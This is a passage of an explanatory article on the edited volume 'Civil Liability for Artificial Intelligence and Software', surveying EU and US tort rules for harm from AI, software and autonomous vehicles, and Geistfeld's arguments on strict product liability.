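# "Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Software": the US–European volume edited by Geistfeld, Karner, Koch and Wendehorst

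## What is the book, and what problem was it written to address?

*Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Software* is a law book about who pays when software or artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm. Its editors are Mark Geistfeld of New York University, Ernst Karner and Christiane Wendehorst of Vienna, and Bernhard Koch of Innsbruck. De Gruyter published it on 21 November 2022, with a 2023 copyright date, as number 37 in the series Tort and Insurance Law. Tort law covers compensation for harm between people who may have no contract with each other, such as a pedestrian and the owner of the car that hit her.

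The volume reprints three texts that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had sponsored and already put online. Two are studies, which the editors date to November 2020 in their *Preface*, and the third, in an annex, is the 2019 report of a Commission expert group. The editors mention "only very minor adjustments" for the reprint. The book appeared about eight weeks after the Commission proposed two new liability directives on 28 September 2022, but it contains advice the Commission already had while drafting them, not commentary on the proposals.

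### The three texts

The annex is the oldest of the three. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on liability for robots. In March 2018 the Commission convened its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies and split it into two formations. One dealt with the EU's existing product liability law. The other, the New Technologies Formation, had sixteen members and considered whether liability law as a whole still fit AI, robots and connected devices. It met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and worked through cases such as self-driving cars, smart homes, drones and automated decisions in finance. The result was *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group Report for short.

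Three of the four editors, Karner, Koch and Wendehorst, were members of that formation and helped to produce the Expert Group Report, which both later studies cite repeatedly. Agreement among the European parts of the volume therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In spring 2020 the Commission's justice department ordered the first study, the *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (the Comparative Study) by Geistfeld, Karner and Koch. Karner and Koch wrote the European part, some 110 pages on how existing tort law in selected countries would treat AI. Its test cases are self-driving vehicles, autonomous lawnmowers and harvesters, and drones. The Commission also wanted information on the United States, which led the field in AI, so Geistfeld wrote an American part of about 50 pages. More than half of those pages are annexes that list state and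 federal measures.

The Commission's brief for the Comparative Study excluded the national laws that implement Directive 85/374/EEC, the EU's first product liability law (the 1985 Directive). This is a large omission because the directive is the main piece of tort law that the EU has harmonised. Readers who want to know when a European manufacturer must pay will have to turn to the other two texts. The study was also intended to be descriptive and made no policy recommendations. Its European part started from the Germanic legal systems, which Karner and Koch knew best.

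Wendehorst wrote the second study, the Software Study, with Yannic Duller, a member of her research team. According to the University of Vienna, they started from the observation that everyone was debating AI and robotics while EU safety and liability law had not yet caught up with software as such. They presented a draft to about thirty senior Commission officials on 23 October 2020 and finished the study the following month. The study sets out 20 guiding principles for legislators and, where the law leaves room, for courts. Wendehorst and Duller use "software" broadly to include an electronic map or a program running on a remote server, as well as code on the user's own device.

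### One accident, three possible defendants

An ordinary road accident illustrates the problem that all three texts address. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied one of the September 2022 proposals, uses such an accident to introduce the routes to compensation. A pedestrian hit by a car may have claims against the driver, the owner and the manufacturer at the same time, and she has to prove something different for each.

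Her claim against the driver is based on fault. She must normally prove that she suffered damage, that the driver acted carelessly or intentionally, and that this fault caused the damage. Fault-based liability is the broadest route because it applies to any wrongdoer, whether a private person or a company, and to any kind of harm that the relevant national law protects against. It is also the most demanding, because she bears the burden of proof and loses if any of the three points remains unproved.

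Strict liability is liability for a risk that materialises, whether or not anyone was at fault. In most EU countries it applies to the owners of motor vehicles, so an injured pedestrian need only show that the car was involved in the accident. The usual justification is that the owner benefits from exposing the public to the danger. Insurance is compulsory, and EU law lets the pedestrian claim directly from the insurer. However, strict liability covers only particular dangers, typically cars, aircraft or nuclear plants, and the list varies from country to country. Legislators have often capped the compensation too.

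Against the manufacturer she can use product liability, the liability of manufacturers and certain sellers for harm from defective products. Carelessness is again beside the point. She has to prove her damage, a defect and the causal link between them, and a car is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The 1985 Directive limited this route in several ways:

- Only natural persons could claim, and only for death, injury or damage to consumer property worth more than €500.
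- The producer's liability ended ten years after the product went into circulation.
- The producer escaped if the defect had probably arisen after that date.
- In most countries the producer also had a development risk defence, meaning that the state of knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

After a road accident the victim seldom needs this third route. The owner's insurer pays her and may then pursue the manufacturer.

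Wendehorst (2022), in *AI liability in Europe*, argued that the victim of a self-driving car is no worse off than before, since the owner's liability and the insurance remain in place. On this view, the remaining dispute is whether owners or manufacturers should pay for the insurance. The expert group, of which Wendehorst was a member, had been a little less sure. It pointed to countries where liability for traffic accidents depends on fault or on the presence of a driver, and to owners injured in their own cars when no other vehicle is involved.

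A robot lawnmower that runs over a child's feet is a harder case. If a gardener had been driving the mower, negligence would be straightforward to prove, and the gardener's employer might also have to pay under vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for harm done by a helper. But the robot can't be liable, and many courts refuse to extend vicarious liability to machines. Most countries also have no strict liability rule for lawnmowers. The child's family therefore gets nothing unless they can prove that the owner neglected some duty, such as supervision or maintenance, or that a defect in the mower caused the accident. The car's victim is better protected, even though the car may well contain more sophisticated AI, because legislators made a special rule for cars long ago.

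### The expert group's diagnosis

The Expert Group traced the strain on these rules to seven features of digital technology:

- Complexity: many components and suppliers interact, so the source of a failure is hard to locate.
- Opacity: a self-taught algorithm can be a black box whose effects people can test but whose workings they struggle to understand.
- Openness: the product is never finished, because it depends on updates and on connections to other systems.
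- Autonomy: the system performs tasks with little or no human supervision and may alter its own algorithms as it learns.
- Predictability, or rather the lack of it: the system responds to new situations in ways that nobody programmed.
- Data-drivenness: it relies on outside information that may be wrong or missing.
- Vulnerability: the channels that let in updates and data also give attackers a way in.

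The experts think each of these changes is gradual and that the disruption comes from their scale and combination. That seems right, and it explains why no single item on the list looks remarkable. Cars were complex long before they contained AI, and courts have always dealt with uncertain causes.

The features affect the three routes to liability differently. Fault-based liability compares what someone did with what a careful person would have done, but careful use of a new kind of autonomous system has no settled definition yet. If a developer used the best available knowledge at launch and the system later learned something harmful, perhaps nobody breached a duty. Causation is a difficulty on every route, though a smaller one under strict liability. The experts contrasted two smoke detectors that fail to sound. An inspection can reveal bad wiring in one, but finding faulty firmware in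 the other takes a careful analysis of the code and how well it suits the hardware. Machine learning makes this analysis harder, and the victim may have to decide whether to pay for an expert before knowing if the case is any good.

Product liability law also had problems. The drafters of the 1985 Directive had in mind a material object that a producer releases once and then no longer controls. It was doubtful whether software counted as a product, especially when sold separately from a device. Liability depended on whether the product was defective when it went into circulation, so it did not cover defects introduced by later updates. A harmful decision that a system had learned to make on its own might not count as a defect, and if it did, the producer could try to invoke the development risk defence. It was also unclear whether lost data counted as damaged property.

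A later example from the European Commission illustrates several of these difficulties. A company runs a fleet of cleaning robots in a city, with an employee supervising remotely. One robot fails to distinguish a colourful pram from a similarly patterned advertising banner behind it, drives into the pram and injures the baby. The image recognition may have erred, the supplier may have failed to offer an update, the cleaning company may have failed to install it, the supervisor may have missed the danger, or a saboteur may have interfered with the sensors. A fault-based claim requires the family to identify one person's failing and connect it to the collision. An expert with access to the robot's logs might rule out some explanations but still be unable to establish the right one. Product liability would not require the family to show how the robot became unsafe, but it would not apply to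 the cleaning company.

The experts found that existing law in the member states gives victims of new technologies "at least basic protection", but they criticized its results. The loss may fall on the wrong person. A private owner used to control nearly everything about a car, whereas the owner of a self-driving car chooses when and where to travel and the producer's algorithms decide the rest, so the producer may be the better person to hold liable. Litigation may also cost so much that a sound claim is worthless in practice.

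The remaining complaint is about inconsistency, and much of the volume's reasoning goes back to it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI surgical robot, the staff take every possible care, and the robot malfunctions unforeseeably. If the patient gets nothing, she is worse off than a patient harmed by a human surgeon's comparable misconduct, for which the hospital would be vicariously liable. The experts' principle of functional equivalence holds that replacing a person with a machine should not deprive a victim of compensation. Wendehorst later applied the same test to a bank whose credit-scoring system wrongly refuses a loan, forcing a customer to sell a business cheaply. The bank may escape liability by showing that it bought the system from a recognised company and deployed it properly. Product liability does not help the customer either, because it normally covers only injury and damage to property.

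Functional equivalence is a modest standard. It requires only that a machine's victim fare no worse than a human's victim, however little the human's victim receives. If a country's law does not hold a hospital liable for its surgeon's mistake, the standard does not require the hospital to be liable for a surgical robot's mistake either. The experts' other general conclusions were also modest. They wanted to adjust liability law and saw no need to replace it. They thought that no single solution could suit every technology, that comparable risks should fall under similar rules, and that fault-based, strict and product liability should continue side by side, alongside contract claims.

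The diagnosis rests on legal analysis and invented cases because there was little other evidence. As late as September 2022, the Commission acknowledged that no court decisions yet showed these problems occurring, because most of the AI systems in question were not on the market. In its public consultation, 167 of 227 respondents agreed that opaque and complex AI could make it hard for victims to prove their case. Businesses were more divided, with 35 of 85 agreeing and 24 disagreeing. Those figures measure opinion. The argument that a victim will struggle to prove the cause of a black box's behaviour is persuasive on its face, but nobody had data on how many people go uncompensated for that reason.

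### Why the machine itself should not be liable

A more radical idea was for the law to treat a robot that acts on its own as the wrongdoer. Companies already have legal personality, which lets them own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an "electronic personality" for robots. The suggestion met heavy criticism across Europe, and the expert group rejected it for the purposes of liability.

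The experts saw no need to make robots legal persons. Harm from even a fully autonomous system is generally attributable to risks for which an existing person or company can answer, and where it isn't, new laws aimed at people would work better than a new kind of legal person. Their second reason was financial. Compensation has to come out of somebody's assets, so a robot with duties and no property would be useless as a defendant. Someone would have to fund it, and those funds would limit what victims could recover. Experience with companies suggested that victims would then try to reach the people behind the robot. If robots were instead to earn and hold their own assets, legislators would first have to settle how a machine enters into legal transactions. The experts also mentioned ethical issues but did not pursue them.

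They tested the idea of legal personhood on a self-driving car that is liable in place of its operator. Someone would have to pay the car's insurance premiums or give it assets to pay damages with. If the car has too little, victims will seek damages from whoever benefits from running it. Giving it enough to match what victims already receive under existing liability and insurance rules would mean that making it a legal person changes nothing of substance.

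This second argument is stronger. The first depends on there always being a suitable person behind the machine, and the word "generally" implies that there might not be. The point about money holds either way, because a robot without an identifiable operator would still need someone to fund it. The group limited its conclusion to liability and took no position on other questions, such as whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

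## How do European fault-based and strict liability rules apply to AI?

When Karner and Koch surveyed European tort law in 2020, it had almost no rules specific to AI. The exceptions were in countries that allowed trials of highly or fully automated vehicles. Anyone else harmed by an AI system had to rely on general tort law. The EU has largely left that law to its member states, except for product liability, so Karner and Koch's part of the Comparative Study is mostly about national differences. Some of these affect whether a victim receives any compensation at all.

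### Proving the cause

The standard of proof determines how convinced a judge must be before treating a fact, such as what caused the harm, as proved. *European Union civil liability frameworks in the age of AI* (Ampovska, 2024) sets out Karner and Koch's comparison of these standards. In Cyprus, Ireland, Malta and the Nordic countries, a fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not. Most continental courts demand much more. Austrian and Czech courts, for example, require a high probability without specifying a percentage. Some other countries define no standard and leave it to the court.

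Suppose the evidence shows a 51% likelihood that an AI system caused the loss, and the other conditions of liability are met. The claimant recovers everything under the lower standard of proof and nothing under the higher one. In a hundred such claims, the lower standard would compensate every claimant, though about 49 of the losses had some other cause, while the higher standard would compensate nobody, though an AI system caused about 51 of the losses. Neither result is attractive, and AI cases seem likely to produce a lot of middling evidence like this.

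One reason is that a neighbour can describe how a gardener handled a mower, but nobody can watch a program mistake a foot for grass. Recreating the accident may not help much either. The European Commission pointed out that some AI systems respond differently to the same input when their internal state has changed, and that a tiny change in the input can also alter the result.

Courts can make it easier for victims to prove their case, mainly through prima facie evidence, where a judge infers the cause from how such events typically unfold. If one car runs into the back of another, a German court will usually infer that the driver behind was careless. Karner and Koch doubted that this would help victims of AI, at least initially, because the inference depends on settled experience, which new technologies lack. Experience will accumulate, but the manufacturer may have replaced the software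 by then.

Access to evidence also varies, since claimants in some countries have stronger rights to obtain information from the other side. The Commission acknowledged that its proposed AI Act would require logs and documentation for high-risk systems but would not give victims a right to see them.

AI is likely to make claims more expensive to bring. The consultancy Deloitte, working for the Commission, asked legal experts in 13 member states and the United Kingdom to estimate the cost of claims from the same hypothetical accidents with and without AI. With AI, the lowest estimate of lawyers' fees in Austria rose by about €6,500 and the highest by about €58,000. In many countries, the estimated combined cost of legal and technical expertise more than doubled. The ranges are wide because the experts were guessing about such cases, but even the smaller Austrian increase would deter someone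 with a modest injury from suing.

If the cause stays uncertain, the victim normally loses. Many countries relax this rule when several people each acted wrongfully and any one of them could have caused the harm. German law makes each of them liable for the whole loss. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code published by a group of academics in 2005, would make each liable in proportion to the likelihood that his activity was the cause. The German rule could help the family whose baby was hit by the cleaning robot if they could show that both the software supplier and the cleaning company were at fault, but not if a software error that was nobody's fault might have caused the harm.

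Legal systems also exclude liability for remote or bizarre consequences, often by asking what was foreseeable. Ampovska reports Yavar Bathaee's argument that black-box AI will defeat most such tests because its creators and users cannot foresee what it will do. That seems too strong for many physical machines. The owner of a robot mower can't predict the particular error that will send it across a boundary, but can foresee that a mower that crosses one might cut someone's foot.

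### Finding somebody at fault

Courts in most member states judge fault by an objective standard, asking whether the defendant took the care that he should have taken. Germanic systems separate wrongfulness, meaning conduct contrary to law, from fault, meaning personal blame for that conduct. French law combines the two under one term, *faute*, and English law reaches a similar result through duties of care.

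Who has to prove fault makes more practical difference. Karner and Koch found three arrangements:

- In many countries the burden lies primarily with the claimant, subject to exceptions.
- In some, including Croatia, the law generally presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it.
- In others the courts allocate the burden case by case.

The exceptions in the first group can be important. National laws often presume fault against parents whose children cause harm or the owners of buildings. The Principles of European Tort Law would go further and let a court reverse the burden of proving fault because of the gravity of the danger. Their drafters intended this for activities that are more dangerous than everyday life but not dangerous enough for strict liability, and a good deal of AI might fit that description.

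A claim with a reversed burden of proof still depends on fault. The reversal helps a victim when somebody was careless but the victim cannot get the evidence. If the system went wrong although the owner took proper care, the owner will produce the maintenance record and win. A private owner may not even need to explain the software. The Commission expected such defendants to argue simply that they had been diligent and had followed the instructions.

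The central issue is therefore what counts as diligence. Karner and Koch thought that ordinary fault rules still apply to automated systems and that the standard of care shifts as automation increases. When a person controls less of a system's operation, there is less of their conduct in operating it to assess. Courts have to look at earlier decisions, such as whether the system suited the place where it was used, whether the user installed the updates, and whether anyone who could have stopped it was monitoring it. Safety legislation can settle some of these questions by prescribing testing or human oversight, because a breach of those rules is good evidence of fault.

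Autonomy makes misconduct hard to show because the system's own decision comes between the human act and the injury. This difficulty largely disappears when AI only gives advice. If a doctor acts on a program's mistaken diagnosis, the patient can identify both the decision and the person who made it, and the Commission saw no AI-specific problem of proof in such cases. The patient need not find out why the program was wrong, but must still show that a careful doctor would not have relied on it, which may become harder as the programs improve.

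Karner and Koch were wary of changing fault rules for AI alone. They imagined two people with identical injuries, one hit by a conventional car and the other by an autonomous one, who both base their claims on someone's wrongdoing. They asked why the second should have an easier claim. The question will matter for years if both kinds of car share the roads. One reasonable answer is that the second victim faces extra obstacles of proof, which the law should remove. But this justifies only as much help as those obstacles require, and it would be difficult to calibrate a rule so finely.

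### Treating the machine as a helper

Vicarious liability seems to offer a way around the problem. If a company is liable for its employee's mistakes, a court could, by analogy, hold it liable for harm caused by the robot that replaced the employee. Karner and Koch considered this possibility after comparing the existing national rules, which differ greatly.

French employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A German employer can avoid liability by showing that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. Austrian law is narrower outside contractual relationships, where the employer is liable only if the helper was unfit for the job or the employer knew the helper to be dangerous. Applying these rules to robots by analogy would carry over their national limits. In Germany, a company that had selected and monitored its robot with care would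 have much the same defence as under ordinary fault-based liability. In Austria, lawyers would argue about whether one malfunction makes a robot unfit.

The analogy also faces a conceptual objection, because vicarious liability normally presupposes a helper who did something wrong, and a machine has no duties to breach. Anat Lior, another scholar discussed by Ampovska, replies that this doesn't matter. Since the AI cannot be liable, she treats the person behind it as the primary wrongdoer, and the victim gets paid either way. But this loses the useful part of the analogy. A court would still need a test for when a machine's behaviour was bad enough to trigger liability, and without one the rule amounts to strict liability for everything the machine does.

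### Three kinds of strict liability

All EU member states have some strict liability, but its scope varies. Austria and Germany, like Liechtenstein and Switzerland outside the EU, limit it to particular dangers listed in special statutes, such as motor vehicles, and apply fault-based liability to everything else. Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary and Slovenia have a general clause on dangerous things or activities, which courts can apply to a new technology without new legislation. A third approach makes people liable for things in their keeping. France is the best-known example, and its rule does not require the thing to be especially dangerous.

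Closed lists of activities subject to strict liability always have gaps, which Karner and Koch called the problem of incompleteness. Countries disagree about whether judges may fill them. Austrian courts have extended strict liability by analogy to operations about as dangerous as the listed ones. German courts refuse to do this and regard additions to the list as the legislator's job. An unlisted machine can therefore be subject to strict liability in Austria but not in Germany, even though the two countries have similar statutes.

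A general clause avoids this difficulty but requires a court to decide whether the particular AI system is dangerous enough for strict liability. Karner and Koch thought it clear that not every system would be. Because the test depends on how dangerous the machine is, the opacity of its software matters only if it adds to that danger. A robot that injures people less often than the human it replaced could fall outside strict liability for that reason, and its few victims would then have to prove fault in the kind of case where fault is hardest to prove.

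Even where strict liability applies, national laws differ on who is liable, which defences are available and how much the victim can recover. A victim whose losses exceed a statutory cap may also need to bring a fault-based claim for the remainder, and would then face the problems of proof that such claims involve.

### Vehicles, drones and harvesters

Karner and Koch tested these rules on three use cases agreed with the Commission. Of the three, autonomous vehicles are the easiest case for a victim outside the car. Under Austrian law, the vehicle owner is liable, according to the University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures*. The law excuses the owner when the accident was unavoidable, but not when it resulted from a defect or failure in the vehicle, so a software failure is no defence.

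Karner and Koch compared how national motor liability rules differ on several points, including the effect of a technical defect, the victim's own carelessness, and the position of the person inside the car. The last point becomes more important with automation. German strict liability, for example, does not compensate people who were involved in operating the vehicle. This exclusion made sense when the driver usually caused the crash, but it makes less sense when the car was driving itself and the driver was allowed to look away from the road.

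Under German law, someone who takes a car without the owner's knowledge or consent replaces the owner as the liable person, unless the owner's carelessness made the theft possible. A victim may be able to find a joyrider at the scene, but if courts treat a remote hacker in the same way, the victim may have a claim against someone the police never identify.

Insurance can deal with some of these gaps directly. Karner and Koch discussed an insurance solution for autonomous vehicles, and Britain had legislated for one in 2018. Under the British scheme, the insurer pays first and can then pursue whoever was responsible, and the insured person in the car can also claim. In its last evaluation of the Motor Insurance Directive, the European Commission found that autonomous vehicles required no changes to it. The Commission must report on this again by December 2030.

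Drones produce a more scattered picture. An international convention of 1952 covers damage on the ground from foreign aircraft but binds only some member states, and EU law regulates drone safety and aircraft insurance without settling who is liable to the person underneath. Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues divided national laws into five groups:

- strict liability rules written for drones
- strict liability for aircraft that also covers some drones
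- strict liability for means of transport that may do so
- a general strict liability rule
- no specific regime at all

Combine harvesters are hard to classify because they are both vehicles and working machines. They may come under motor vehicle liability, liability for things, a general clause or fault alone. At the time of the study, Germany exempted vehicles that could not exceed 20 km/h from strict motor liability, and its courts had declined to apply that liability when a farm machine did damage purely through its work in a field. But German law treated drones as aircraft and made their keepers strictly liable. Someone hit by a small camera drone could therefore have an easier claim than someone run over by a slow harvester. This difference comes from fitting new machines into categories that legislators drew up for other reasons.

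### The lawnmower, worked through

Suppose a robot lawnmower rolls out of a front garden onto the pavement and cuts a passer-by's foot. The owner installed it according to the manual, kept the software up to date and checked the boundary that morning. The mower miscalculated where the garden ended, and nobody can say why.

Germany has no general liability for things. No strict liability statute covers lawnmowers, and the courts will not extend one by analogy, so the passer-by must prove fault. Her injury and its cause are obvious, but she must also identify something the owner should have done differently. Anyone who creates a source of danger must take reasonable precautions, so she might argue that it was careless to run the mower unattended beside an unfenced pavement. If the judge agrees, she must still show that a fence or a watchful owner would have prevented the accident. If the judge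 thinks that following the manual was enough, she gets nothing from the owner. Reversing the burden of proof would not change this result, because the owner can prove that he was careful.

In France, the owner would be liable as the mower's keeper, the person with the power to use, direct and control it, even if he installed it carefully. The passer-by has to show that the mower played an active part in her injury, which French courts presume when a moving object touches the victim. The owner can avoid liability by proving an unforeseeable and irresistible outside event, and carelessness by the passer-by may reduce what he owes. An error in the mower's own software is not an outside event, so she wins without anyone having to explain what the software did.

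The owner could also try to pass liability back to the manufacturer. French courts have sometimes separated control over a thing's behaviour from control over its internal structure, originally in a case about an exploding oxygen cylinder. A manufacturer that updates and monitors the mower remotely arguably keeps control of its structure. The passer-by would then have to worry about whether the owner or the manufacturer was the keeper, a kind of dispute she can normally avoid under liability for things.

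Other countries fall between these results. Belgian law also makes people liable for things in their keeping, but the passer-by would have to show that the mower was defective. A Czech court would need to decide how dangerous the mower was. An Austrian court could in theory extend strict liability by analogy, though it would be unlikely to do so for a slow garden machine. In its study, Deloitte put lawnmowers in a lower risk category than vehicles and drones, but accepted that they could cause serious injuries.

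Courts normally apply the law of the country where the injury happens, wherever the mower came from. If the owner and the victim both live in the same other country, that country's law applies instead. For example, if a German neighbour's mower injures a German visitor at a holiday home in Alsace, German law would apply, and the visitor might lose a claim that a French passer-by injured in the same place would win.

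French law is better for the victim, but it makes a private householder bear the risk of software he cannot inspect. This could affect whether people buy such machines. A behavioural study for the Commission surveyed 8,079 people in eight countries and used a robot lawnmower as one of its examples. Participants were more willing to buy when their own exposure to liability was low. They were even more willing when it was low because the injured person could easily get compensation from someone else, rather than because she would struggle to prove her case. Participants apparently cared about the injured person too, though answers to mock newspaper interviews are only a rough guide to what people buy.

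### What the survey can support

Karner and Koch's overall conclusion was that at least some victims of AI might, they feared, receive too little compensation or none, and they expected results to differ between member states because of peculiarities in national law. The expectation of different results is well supported, since it follows from rules already in force, but the fear about compensation is a prediction about how courts will handle evidence.

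Karner and Koch lacked the budget and time to survey the whole EU, so they chose examples from different legal families. These examples show that important differences exist, but not how common each rule is. The Commission supplemented their work with a separate comparative study for the European Parliament. The use cases all involve moving machines that collide with people or objects. They are less informative about credit-scoring or recruitment systems, where the loss is often purely financial and strict liability rules may not cover it. The study also leaves out product liability, so it does not cover the claim that the German passer-by would probably try next, against the mower's manufacturer.

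## What did Geistfeld contribute on US law, and what has he argued since?

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law. Judges developed it case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute. To describe who pays when AI causes harm, Geistfeld had to find out what legislation existed and explain how courts would probably rule where there was none.

### The report for the Commission

Geistfeld and colleagues explained that the Commission wanted only key aspects and selected states, and the result is a survey with a short analysis. Its contents list gives a fair idea of how little law there was. Federal legislation expressly about AI takes up less than a page. State legislation gets about five pages, as do older statutes that could apply to AI although they weren't written for it. The general account of how state tort law applies to AI is about two pages long. Many of the measures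 in the annexes, which show the position in 2020, set up commissions, fund research or mention AI in a trade agreement, and have little to do with liability.

Autonomous vehicles had attracted more legislation, and Geistfeld gave them about nine pages. He separated states that allowed vehicles without a human operator from states that required one, then covered insurance, duties in the event of a crash, and liability for the crash itself. *Civil Liability for Motor Vehicle Crashes in the United States* (Geistfeld, 2024), a later chapter with a cut-off date of 1 June 2020, probably draws on the same research. In it, he counted 35 states and the District of Columbia with statutes on autonomous vehicles. Most of the statutes set conditions for operating one. Only a few states had their own framework for crash liability, so state tort law would govern in the rest. Under that law, manufacturers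 in the vast majority of states were strictly liable for defects that caused a crash.

Federal law could change this, because it overrides conflicting state law. Geistfeld expected that federal standards would eventually determine how safely an autonomous vehicle must perform, and that complying with them would protect manufacturers from tort claims. If a vehicle fell short of a standard and crashed as a result, the responsible party would still be liable under state law.

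Such standards have been slow to arrive. In March 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, issued a rule on protecting people in vehicles without manual controls. Pankey (2023), in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, thought the rule did little more than update existing standards. It clarified, for example, that children should not sit in the driver's seat while the car drives itself.

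States have done more. According to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025), legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles that year. Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia enacted laws. Missouri legislators considered bills that would assign liability for defects and negligent operation. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* called this premature, since courts could adapt tort law and there was no evidence yet that it was inadequate.

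The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Congress had still enacted no AI law with broad regulatory powers by June 2025. The law firm White & Case describes newer American rules as aimed at particular uses, such as employment, health care and companion chatbots. Courts have also begun to hear the first large group of tort suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that legislatures are writing liability rules too, often with chatbot-related suicides in mind. These developments came after Geistfeld wrote in 2020.

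### Negligence and defective products

Negligence is the main American form of fault-based liability. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), it imposes a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. The claimant must prove much the same points as in a European fault-based claim, but to the lower standard of proof that also applies in Ireland and the Nordic countries.

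Product liability is strict in the United States too, but how strict it is in practice depends on the defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a bad weld in one car. The seller pays even if its quality control was excellent.
- A design defect affects every unit. Most states apply a risk-utility test, which asks whether a safer design would have been worth its cost and drawbacks. Some still ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect.
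- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger.

The risk-utility test is close to negligence, since a manufacturer that made sensible trade-offs will usually win. This matters for AI because every copy of a program is normally the same, so a victim will seldom find a flaw unique to one copy and has to challenge the design instead.

Product liability also applies only to products, so if a court regards software as a service, the victim normally has to prove negligence. In his casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2025) noted that courts were only starting to address whether software is a product.

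### One driver for a whole fleet

Geistfeld worked on autonomous vehicles well before the Commission's study. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), he argued that uncertainty about liability was holding back a technology that would save lives, and that established tort rules could remove most of the uncertainty.

He saw no new problem with driver assistance, because a human is still driving. Pankey illustrates this with a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a case that ordinary negligence law can deal with. The driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip and received seven warnings. He did not react to a lorry he could have seen for at least seven seconds.

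The same operating system drives every fully autonomous car in a fleet. If one of these cars hits a cyclist at dusk, Geistfeld would have the court look at the fleet's overall record rather than try to work out whether the software should have recognised her from those particular sensor readings, which would be expensive and perhaps impossible. Under his proposal, the manufacturer has met its duty to design the system reasonably safely if adequate testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional cars. NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* connects this proposal to his study of how driverless cars are programmed, in particular the fact that the cars share what they learn.

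The manufacturer must also warn buyers that some crashes will still happen. Geistfeld suggested disclosing the annual premium for insuring the car. Insurers can calculate it from fleet data, and buyers can compare premiums without understanding crash statistics.

Geistfeld wanted NHTSA to turn the testing and warning duties into federal rules, so that manufacturers would face the same requirements in every state. Pankey counts mandatory software updates as a third rule. In her example, a car fails to detect a black cat on a black road, and the manufacturer then has to send the fix to every car it has sold. Manufacturers would remain strictly liable for faulty hardware and programming errors, and probably for hacking, though Geistfeld outlined ways to limit that liability. They could also be negligent for designing a car to protect its passengers at the expense of bystanders.

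The drawback is that the cyclist would normally have no design claim against the manufacturer if the car was working properly and belonged to a sufficiently safe fleet, even if an attentive human would have stopped in time. In Austria, the vehicle's owner would still be strictly liable to her. Pankey broadly supported the plan but doubted that NHTSA would adopt it soon. She also thought that cost and public distrust, not just uncertainty about liability, were delaying driverless cars.

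The plan depends heavily on whether the car was working properly. The manufacturer is strictly liable if a malfunction caused the crash, but may owe nothing if the crash came from the risk that remains in a well-designed system. Geistfeld returned to this distinction in July 2026.

### The perfection tax

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes Restatements, which summarise the case law and often influence courts. Section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* set out the modern rule of strict product liability. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. It defines malfunctions the same way, because nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects. In his recent *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld argues that defining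 malfunctions this way was a mistake, and that AI makes it a serious one.

The definition works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it inflates as intended and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag did not malfunction.

AI developers usually express a safety measure as a result to avoid, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The evident intent is then to achieve the safe result, so every crash counts as a malfunction, even if the developer designed the system well and the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls the resulting strict liability a "perfection tax".

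He objects to it because it can make a company that does more for safety easier to sue. In an invented example, one chatbot company installs a filter that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous answers, and a competitor installs none. If an answer that gets through the filter leads to an injury, the first company is strictly liable because it meant to block that answer. The competitor never tried to block anything, so someone injured by its chatbot has to prove that leaving out the filter was a design defect.

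Geistfeld's solution is to return to what he regards as the original meaning of section 402A. Building on work by the tort scholar Michael Green, he reads the section as a warranty that tort law imposes on products. The seller cannot disclaim it, and the victim needs no contract with the seller. A product breaches this warranty when it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a filter or a driverless car to be perfect, so an accident would not by itself prove a malfunction.

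Courts may not need this remedy. A judge could take a less literal view of intent and reason that a company whose own tests predicted one failure in a hundred did not really intend there to be none. The remedy also depends heavily on warnings. Developers would be tempted to warn about everything, and the injured cyclist never saw the warning that came with the car. The insurance premium in Geistfeld's 2017 plan deals with excessive warnings fairly well, because a manufacturer that overstates the risk will lose customers. It is hard to think of an equally simple figure for a chatbot.

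### Paying for the same injury twice

Many tort scholars favor strict enterprise liability, which would make businesses that distribute AI commercially liable for the harm it causes, without proof of negligence or a defect. They think that opaque AI will usually make both too hard to prove. Strict liability would give the businesses a reason to make their systems safer, and their liability insurance would compensate the victims.

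Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this reasoning leaves out part of the cost. Many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. When the distributor's liability insurer also pays for the injury, two policies cover the same loss. Distributors recover the cost of their policy through higher prices, so the people the rule is meant to protect pay for both. Strict liability would greatly increase the number of successful claims and therefore the amount of duplicate cover.

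The following figures are invented. Suppose 100,000 people own a household robot, everyone has health insurance, and each injury leads to $50,000 in medical bills. Under a negligence rule, only ten victims a year can prove their case. Strict liability makes the manufacturer more careful, which prevents ten injuries a year, but all the remaining victims recover damages.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
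|---|---|---|
| Injuries per year | 100 | 90 |
| Paid by health insurers | $5.0 million | $4.5 million |
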